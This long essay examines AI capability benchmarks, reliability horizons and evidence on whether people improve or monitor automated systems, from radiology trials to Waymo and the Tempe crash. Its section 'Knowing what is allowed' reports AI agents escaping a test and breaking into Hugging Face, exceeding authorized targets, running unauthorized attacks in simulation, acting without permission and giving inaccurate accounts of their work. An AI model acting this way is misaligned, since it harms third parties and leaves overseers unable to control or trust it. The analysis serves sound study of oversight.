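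How well robots handle objects depends on the setting. Brynjolfsson's example was a robot that clears tables in a crowded restaurant without breaking the dishes or terrifying the customers. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 figure from Stanford's AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Unlike a kitchen, which changes every time someone cooks, a factory can keep the parts, lighting and bins the same every day.

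### From pronouns to unfamiliar games

In 2012 the computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge. One of its questions asks what is too big in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle which one is meant, but people can tell from their experience of packing bags.

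At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58% right, when guessing would have got about half. Three years later, Sakaguchi and colleagues reported in *WinoGrande* (2019) that a language model had reached 90% on a standard set of these questions. They also wrote a much larger set and removed questions that could be answered from word associations alone. On that set, their best model got 79%, while people got 94%. Davis, Morgenstern and three colleagues later accepted that machines had defeated the challenge, but denied that the machines had acquired common sense.

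The sceptics had a point, since a program can pass a test in a way its designers didn't foresee. But they could raise this objection after any test, and if they always do, no result could ever count against their view. Building a test that can't be passed that way is more useful.

The ARC puzzles are meant to test reasoning rather than recall, so they use unpublished problems. Even so, a model can be trained on similar ones. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version, the model's reasoning used the right colour for each number code, although the prompt didn't say which colours the numbers stood for. Its training data had evidently included such puzzles.

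ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what each key does, what the objects are and what counts as winning, then use all this in later, harder levels. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so cultural knowledge doesn't help.

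The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people who completed the same level. Taking twice as many moves earns 25% for that level, and taking ten times as many earns 1%, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a machine finished 60% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified if at least two finished it, so the foundation's statement that humans can solve every game doesn't mean that everyone can.

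Scores have risen very quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a test built to expose what machines lacked. The best AI model scored 0.50% when the test launched. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

#### Why 99.9% is a different result

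Astra also scored 99.9%, but with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness connects every company's model in the same simple way and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

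Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score was on the standard harness, so part of that gap comes from the change of harness. OpenAI had already shown in July that, with OpenAI's own harness, Sol could solve all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

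The 62.7% figure is the better measure of progress since March, but 99.9% may be more relevant to whether a machine could do a job, because an employer would use whichever arrangement worked best. Astra, using the Provider Adapter and its maximum reasoning setting, needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong.

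The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they finished it. So a machine can match human adaptability and still cost much more than people do, though the price of a given level of AI performance tends to fall.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect. In a mill, by contrast, customers change their minds and workers forget to mention things. The results are strong evidence that machines can learn an unfamiliar system by acting on it, but much weaker evidence about situations where nobody agrees on what counts as success.

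### When half the time isn't enough

A system may be able to do a task but not reliably enough to be left in charge of it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of task a system can complete. If a system succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours, its 50% time horizon is four hours, though the system may finish them much sooner. Margondai and colleagues report that this horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024, mainly on software and research-engineering tasks.

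An agent that succeeds half the time is good enough for some purposes. A programmer who can recognize a working program can run the agent ten times and keep a program that works. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten attempts fail is less than one in 1,000. A machine that steers a car or doses a patient can't make ten attempts and have someone discard the bad ones.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested a simple way to work out the horizon for higher reliability. Assume that a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If its 50% horizon is T, its chance of completing a task of length t is

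p = (1/2)^(t/T).

With a T of 16 hours, the system completes half of all 16-hour tasks and a quarter of all 32-hour tasks. The same formula gives the longest task it can complete at any required success rate.

| Required success rate | Longest task, if the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | about 5 hours |
| 90% | about 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 99% | about 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | less than a minute and a half |

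Under the formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, while Margondai and colleagues put it at roughly a quarter. They also warn that estimates for near-perfect reliability are much more uncertain. The last rows illustrate how steep the fall could be and are not measurements. If horizons keep doubling, though, the short ones will grow too. The 99% horizon would take about six doublings to go from 14 minutes to 16 hours, or three and a half years at the seven-month rate.

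Control is sometimes easier than this suggests, because a control loop can correct its own mistakes. An engine governor is slightly wrong most of the time and does no harm. The important measure is how often a system makes a mistake it can't detect or undo.

An average can also hide where mistakes occur. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, judged how urgently patients needed care. They used 60 cases written by doctors and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down. In about half of the emergencies, the service recommended less urgent care than a visit to an emergency department. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but missed some less obvious ones, including a dangerous complication of diabetes. In borderline cases,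 a relative's reassurance often changed the advice, usually towards less urgent care.

A sensible nurse knows that a relative who says "It's probably nothing" may just be hoping so. The service had plenty of medical knowledge but sometimes gave such remarks too much weight. The cases were written descriptions rather than real patients, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the error rate may be out of date. But a patient deciding whether to go to hospital can't tell whether hers is a textbook case.

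### Knowing what is allowed

A builder who has to finish a wall by Friday may find the gate to the site locked. He could go home, break the lock, or telephone the owner. He might be able to break the lock reliably, but the owner never gave him permission. She also never told him not to, because she assumed he would know.

AI agents face the same problem whenever something blocks a task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of what a model does when its task is difficult or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

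Better models may not stay within their limits more reliably. Astra did better than Sol in one test of staying within its authority, but the British government's AI Security Institute later found it more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Then OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, which matters to anyone who wants to supervise such a system by reading its reports.

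Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The model had improved on "model laziness", meaning that it gave up less often before finishing a task. But persistence is useful only if the model can tell an obstacle from a prohibition. If training rewards finishing the task and ignores whether the model broke a rule to do so, it will favour breaking rules that stand in the way. This is only one possible explanation of what went wrong, which OpenAI said it would investigate.

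The model may also have had common sense and failed anyway. A model may be able to explain why a builder shouldn't break a lock and still do the equivalent when a task depends on it. People do this too, but they can lose their jobs or go to prison for it.

OpenAI treated the problem as fixable. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after holding back the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The release shows that OpenAI considered the new model acceptable, but outsiders have reason to want other judgements as well, because Astra behaved so differently in two tests.

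### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis must be able to drive, do so reliably for millions of miles, and identify when they may break an ordinary rule. The last is difficult when, for example, a lorry blocks a narrow street. The taxi can easily steer around it, but only by crossing a line that it normally mustn't cross. Whether it should do so depends partly on whether the lorry is unloading or about to move.

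Waymo's cars can send such questions to remote staff, who see the view from the cameras. A worker may confirm that a road is closed, say which lane is open or suggest a path. She contributes a small piece of common sense, but the car's software controls the steering and brakes and can reject her suggestion if it detects a danger.

The best-known figures on how often cars need such help are old. In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then head of Cruise, said its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. The company told CNBC that this meant a request about every four or five miles, and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Twenty cars that each need help 3% of the time would keep one assistant busy for 60% of a shift. Vogt said many requests resolved themselves before anyone looked, because the cars sent them early as a precaution.

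Waymo has since used fewer assistants per car. In February 2026 it told an American senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each assistant helps one car at a time, at most 2.3% of the fleet can get help at once. Some cars are always parked or charging, so the limit is higher as a share of the cars being driven, and the figures don't prove that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did.

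Such ratios work only if the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some cars still sent remote staff requests for confirmation. So many arrived together that answers were delayed, and stopped taxis added to the traffic jams. If 350 cars send questions to 70 people at the same time and each answer takes a minute, the last cars wait five minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction.

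The cars could already handle most of those junctions, and the confirmations were a precaution against rare mistakes. Waymo could reduce the requests by giving the software more authority, but its staff would then have fewer chances to catch errors. On an ordinary day, the system still needs human common sense, but very little per car. Keeping 3,000 ordinary taxis on the road takes 3,000 drivers, while Waymo had 70 people answering requests.

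## Whether people improve the decisions of capable machines

Waymo's assistants help only when a car sends a request. Many organizations instead use a machine to advise on every case and leave the final decision to a person. A loan officer who sees a credit score, or a radiologist who sees the probability of a disease, can accept the machine's answer or overrule it. When the machine alone is more accurate than the person alone, this arrangement can lead to worse decisions than using only the machine.

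Suppose a machine decides 90 of 100 loan applications correctly, and a loan officer then reviews them all. She corrects 4 of the machine's 10 mistakes but reverses 8 of its correct decisions, leaving 86 correct. Her bank may well remember the mistakes she caught, but it would have made four more correct decisions without her review.

To improve on a machine's decision, a person has to know something the machine doesn't and recognize when that knowledge should change the answer. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such cases broken legs. A formula may predict very well that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. People also overrule formulas when they wrongly think they have found such an exception.

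Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out the exact condition for yes-or-no decisions. Assume that the loan officer never changes an answer on which she and the machine agree. The final decision then differs from the machine's only when she overrules it, so

gain over the machine = P(she overrules a wrong answer) − P(she overrules a right answer).

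In the example, this is 0.04 − 0.08, a loss of 4 percentage points.

The condition gets harder to meet as machines improve, because there are fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers to reverse. Suppose a new machine gets 99 of 100 applications right, and the officer still fixes 40% of mistakes and reverses about 9% of correct answers. On average, she would fix 0.4 mistakes and reverse 8.8 correct answers. To break even, she could reverse no more than about one correct answer in 250.

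### What people add on average

Most experiments have failed to meet this condition. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance by g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

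That second comparison is the right one for deciding whether to add a person to a good machine, though it is a little harsh because an employer has to choose between a person and a machine before knowing which will do better. The results varied widely with the kind of task and with whether the person or the machine was better at it.

| Experiments | g, compared with the better of person and AI alone |
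|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. The gain for creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide between a person and a machine, since the person can supply the idea and the machine the routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers.

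One research team used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI got 73% right, people alone got 55%, and people with the AI got 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again got 73% right, but people alone got 81% and people with the AI got 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

Doctors show the same pattern. Campagner and colleagues re-analysed seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three studies, the doctors' initial diagnoses were slightly more accurate than the AI's, and their final decisions were more accurate than either. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors' initial diagnoses, and the accuracy of their final decisions fell between the two.

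In all four studies where doctors working with AI failed to beat the AI alone, Campagner and colleagues' counts show that doctors made more errors by rejecting the machine's right answers than by accepting its wrong ones. In the study of knee scans, radiologists kept a wrong answer 238 times when the machine was right, and gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one only 21 times. Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong machine can discourage doctors from correcting it, but in these studies that was the smaller problem. Asking doctors to commit to an answer before they see the machine's may encourage them to keep their wrong answers.

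#### Newer AI and more practice

These results could be out of date, since most of the experiments before mid-2023 used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) reviewed 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, code or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. AI agents did nearly all the reviewing, and the human checks on their work were small. Even so, it is striking that the pattern held after such a large change in the technology.

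People might do better with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. They therefore had little chance to learn when to trust the machine.

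Only ten of the papers included conditions that gave people this feedback. People and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when people got feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when they didn't (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI gave explanations, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two if people got no feedback (g = −0.31) and may have done better if they did (g = 0.30). None of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain these results. Feedback is also hard to provide for some of the decisions that matter most in this debate, such as corporate strategies.

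### What radiologists know and how they use it

An experiment with radiologists separated knowing something the machine doesn't from using that knowledge well. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, and sometimes they saw the patient's clinical history, such as vital signs and laboratory results. Five experienced specialists supplied the standard for a correct diagnosis. The AI used only the X-ray, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

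Seeing the clinical history moved the radiologists' assessments 4% closer to the specialists' standard. The AI's estimates didn't help on average, although the radiologists shifted their own estimates towards them. Confident estimates that a disease was absent improved the assessments, while uncertain estimates made them worse.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having pneumonia, and a shadow on her X-ray raises that to 67%, or odds of two to one. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is also 67%. A radiologist who treats this estimate as new evidence doubles the odds again, to four to one, and becomes 80% sure by counting the same shadow twice.

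The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have been more accurate than 86% of them, a modest gain. The radiologists' advantage also came from access to patient records, which are hard to use for training AI because of legal and practical obstacles. A hospital that overcame those obstacles could give the machine the same information.

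#### Dividing the cases

Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to send each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. Dividing the cases this way can improve accuracy even if the radiologist is less accurate than the AI overall. Suppose the AI has high confidence in 80 cases and gets 78 of them right, and has low confidence in 20 and gets 12 right, for a total of 90. If a radiologist who would get 15 of the low-confidence cases right decides only those, the total rises to 93, because she can't overrule the AI's correct answers in the other 80.

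For this to work, the machine's confidence must be low in the cases it is likely to get wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 review gives some support for dividing the work. In it, combinations of people and AI did better where each handled different parts of a task, though this too is only a correlation.

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how a firm should divide a budget for human answers among many tasks where AI makes a cheap first prediction. If the tasks are equally important and cost the same to check, the number of human answers for each should be proportional to the square root of the variance that the AI's prediction leaves unexplained, so a task with nine times the unexplained variance gets three times as many answers. The saving was small on a real survey with 68 questions, where the method needed at most 4.5% fewer human answers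 than an even split for the same accuracy. The saving is larger when tasks differ more in importance, cost and difficulty.

### Doctors and language models

The AI in the radiology experiment had less information than the doctors, but in trials with written cases, a language model can be given everything the doctor reads. HCPLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy* describes one such trial, run in late 2023 with doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnoses. Doctors without it had a median score of 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

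Some of the same researchers thought a better way of working might help the doctors. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 70 doctors and the same cases. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, then the model set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticized both sets of diagnoses. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they gave their opinion before seeing the model's, and 85% when they saw the model's first. The model alone averaged 87%.

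The new arrangement therefore helped the doctors, but there was no sign that they improved the model's results. The difference between 85% and 87% could be chance, so the doctors may have made the results slightly better or worse. When doctors answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's answer and fell in 12.

The trial also showed that the model's opinion was less independent once it had seen the doctor's. In a sample of cases where the model answered first, its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time. When the model had already seen the doctor's answer, this rose to 48%. A second opinion influenced by the first is less likely to catch mistakes in it.

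The model in that trial was a version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Later evidence doesn't clearly favour pairing doctors with models. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a language model that European regulators had cleared for medical diagnosis. Using it saved time on each case but didn't make diagnoses more accurate. epocrates describes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed doctors on a range of difficult diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. If models are becoming better than doctors at diagnosis, a doctor who overrules one is more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

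### Consultants on the wrong kind of task

Relying on a machine can also lead people to make mistakes they wouldn't have made alone. In 2023 researchers at Harvard Business School gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group two kinds of work and let some of them use GPT-4. When developing new products, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. On a client's business problem that the researchers had chosen because AI handled it badly, those with AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer.

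The consultants gave the AI too much weight, whereas the radiologists gave it too little, so the problem is hard to fix with a general instruction to trust machines more or less. The consultants needed to recognize which task the AI could do well, but a fluent answer to the business problem would have looked much like a fluent answer to the other task.

A newer model might well solve that problem, and people would then be right to follow its answer. But they would still have to notice that AI had become capable of such work. A consultant who learned in 2023 not to trust AI with client problems could be overruling correct answers by 2026.

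### Chess after the centaurs

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that play better than they do. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted a form of chess in which players could consult a computer. Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mix of people and programs, and players called such a team a centaur. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* lists eight large online events between 2005 and 2008. According to *The Rise and Fall*, two amateurs from New Hampshire won the first, although grandmasters with powerful hardware led the other three teams in the final. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than the player's strength.

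Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that in centaur chess, where a person and chess programs play as a team, the human mainly decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed. The human usually didn't contribute better moves. Choosing between programs could still improve the team's play, because the programs had different weaknesses and a skilled operator could tell which one to trust in a given position.

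The advantage disappeared as the programs improved. *AI in Chess* (2026) puts the end at about 2014, which is only a rough date, and gives the gap between the best program and the best human as 820 points on the Elo scale, which predicts results from differences in rating. A player who is 820 points weaker has an expected score per game of

1/(1 + 10^(820/400)),

or about 0.009, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. That is less than one point in 100 games. People and programs earn their ratings mostly in separate competitions, so the figure is approximate, but anyone who overrules such a program will nearly always be wrong.

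Choosing between programs has become useful again, because the leading ones now work on different principles. But Marginal Revolution reports that a program makes the choice. People had moved from choosing moves to choosing programs, and then a machine took over that task too.

People still play and watch chess, although human skill no longer helps anyone find the best move. ChessBase describes how players prepare with programs and then have to remember the analysis at the board, while sensible opponents try to lead the game away from it. Big Think reports interest in fast games and in Chess960, which shuffles the starting position, partly because both make computer preparation less useful. When Magnus Carlsen defended his world title in London, the chess public watched him rather than the much stronger programs playing each other online at the time, according to The New Atlantis.

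### What the experiments leave out

Defenders of human judgement can reply that chess is a special case. Both sides see the whole board, the rules fix the goal, and nobody outside the game suffers from a bad move. Laboratory tasks share some of these features. The researchers give everyone a file and decide what counts as correct, and the answers don't affect the patient. At work, people may know things that aren't in the file, and they may have to decide what they want and answer for the result.

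Of these, private information has the best evidence. Clinical history helped the radiologists, and *Human-AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* reports a similar benefit in a comparison based on real hospital cases. Doctors improved after seeing a strong model's suggestions, and models improved when given the doctors' lists of possible diagnoses. So a doctor can contribute even when the machine makes the final decision. How long this lasts depends on how much of what doctors learn at the bedside is recorded.

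Judgement about goals is harder to test this way. A patient with throat cancer might accept a lower chance of survival to keep her voice, and a more accurate diagnosis can't settle whether she should. Scoring doctors against a list of correct answers largely ignores this payoff judgement. The objection is therefore fair, but it only identifies a gap in the evidence, because the trials don't show whether a doctor would help her decide better than a machine that asks the same questions.

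The radiology experiment gives some reason to doubt that the poor results came from people taking less care because they weren't responsible for a real outcome. Agarwal and colleagues paid some participants for accuracy, which made no significant difference to the effect of the AI, and the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had first read the same scans for real patients. Responsibility can still be a good reason to keep a person in charge, because a patient or a court may want someone to answer for the decision, but that doesn't mean the decision will be better.

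A large study in a real workplace gives only limited support to the idea that people improve the decisions of capable machines. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans a month, at the same speed as before, and patient mortality didn't change. This suggests that people and AI can work together safely on a large scale, but it doesn't show that the radiologists made the AI more accurate, because no patients had their scans read by AI alone.

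The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped looking as hard, which is one form of automation bias. Some radiologists still rejected half of the reported clots, while others accepted nearly all. If they were reading similar scans, at least some must have overruled the AI too often or too rarely.

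## Whether people can monitor automated systems

A radiologist who works with AI still looks at each scan, but someone who monitors an automatic system may have nothing to do for hours, because she steps in only when it goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this job is close to impossible. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, but people who supervise software now face much the same problems.

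### Bainbridge's ironies

Her argument starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail.

Bainbridge concluded that a person who monitors an automated system has "an impossible task". Designers automate control because the computer does the job better than the operator, yet they expect her to judge whether it is working properly. If the computer uses more measurements than she can, and works faster, she can't check its decisions in real time. She can only judge whether they look acceptable, which is a poor test if the firm bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the process.

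This argument is slightly overstated, because checking a result can be easier than producing it. A miller who could never work out the best valve setting can still smell flour burning. The argument is strongest where a bad result is as hard to recognize as a bad decision.

Taking over in an emergency is difficult because the operator has no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Something is probably wrong with the plant, so the operator also needs more skill than usual, and she may have lost some of it through lack of practice. A firm can't solve this by hiring unskilled monitors, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) points out, because they wouldn't know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

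Automatic control can also hide a fault. Suppose a boiler is slowly losing pressure. Each time the engine slows slightly, the governor opens the steam valve a little wider, which keeps the engine running at nearly 60 turns a minute. The attendant notices nothing until the valve is fully open and the speed suddenly drops. Without the governor, he would have seen the engine slowing much earlier. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to monitor the variables they were correcting for unusual changes.

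Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Bainbridge was also sceptical of making operators write down readings, the traditional way to keep them alert, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Watching, trusting and taking over

Bainbridge based her view of attention on the work of Norman Mackworth, who began studying lookouts and radar operators during the Second World War. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step a second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times every half-hour. In a two-hour session, they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

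According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Mackworth's volunteers did better than that suggests, since they still caught over 70% of the jumps at the end. That rate might be good enough for spotting burnt loaves but not for monitoring a nuclear reactor, where a missed signal can do much more harm.

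People who rely on a machine to help them monitor a system can also miss problems it fails to report or follow its advice when it is wrong. Both errors are called automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that prompted them to respond to events and was usually but not always correct. When the aid failed to report an event, these students missed it about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without the aid. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students with the aid followed it about two-thirds of the time.

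The participants were students, not pilots, but when Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010, they found the same bias in experts and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They explained it mainly by how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do looks less often at whatever usually works without them. The habit is sensible most of the time, which may be why it is so hard to break.

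Margondai and colleagues call automatic acceptance of AI output the main way teams of people and AI fail. The diagnostic studies don't fully support this, since the doctors in them rejected the machine's right answers more often than they accepted its wrong ones. But those doctors had examined the case before they saw the machine's answer, while someone monitoring an automated system often hasn't formed a view yet.

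Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied what happens when such a person has to take over. In their 1995 experiment, people made decisions in a car navigation task with different amounts of help from a computer, ranging from no help to the computer deciding everything. When the computer failed, people who had left everything to it took longer to make their next decisions than people who had been deciding for themselves. They had taken in about as much information as the others but understood less of what it meant. The problem was smaller when people had kept part of the decision, so designers can reduce it by automating less.

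### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was in control, and relied on the operator to be attentive.

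The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her or predicted her path, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Smart Cities Dive reports that it repeatedly changed its classification of her and recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert person can do little with 1.2 seconds' warning, so the operator could have prevented the crash only by watching the road all along.

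The operator of the automated vehicle was looking at her phone, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her.

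The operator had been supervising the car for about 19 minutes, less than the half-hour for which Bainbridge thought people could keep watch effectively, and she had stopped looking. So the crash is a poor example of the decline that Mackworth measured, in which people look steadily and still miss a rare signal. Her behaviour fits better with what Parasuraman and Manzey describe, although a distracted driver in an ordinary car can do the same.

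The board also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, according to Fortune, while Cruise used two. Uber's testing unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. A second operator could also have watched the road, and the first would have found it harder to watch a video with a colleague beside her.

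Uber later told the board that its new software would have recognized the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, better software would have been a more dependable safeguard than the operator. But Uber learned which fault to correct only after the crash. Until then, it depended on the operator to notice faults it hadn't foreseen.

### More work than anyone can check

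Someone who checks finished work doesn't have to react within seconds, but she can still run out of time. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 replies to customers a day, and 1% of them contain a serious mistake. A checker spends one minute on each reply and spots 80% of the mistakes in the replies she reads. She reads 480 replies in eight hours without a break. These contain about 5 of the day's 10 mistakes, and she catches about 4.

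Now the firm sends 10,000 replies a day, with 100 mistakes among them. She still reads 480 replies and catches about 4 mistakes. She works as well as before, but the number of mistakes that reach customers rises from 6 to 96. If she tried to look at every reply, she would have less than three seconds for each, and if she spotted only 4% of the mistakes at that speed, she would again catch 4.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

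The number of submissions grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because more people were submitting, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many submissions to review.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Submissions with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Submissions with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

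People did more than twice as many reviews as before, even though the percentage of submissions they reviewed fell. For every 100 submissions at the start, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. When there were 3.1 times as many submissions, they reviewed about 211 and left about 99, so the number of changes that no one else had looked at rose ninefold.

Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three submissions a month, while her silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers may still have read these submissions carefully, but the pattern is what we would expect from people who are short of time.

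The code didn't obviously get worse. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviews may have caught what people would have caught, or many of the earlier human reviews may not have caught much. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that their measures miss many defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on what developers could spend on it, so other firms may see a smaller change.

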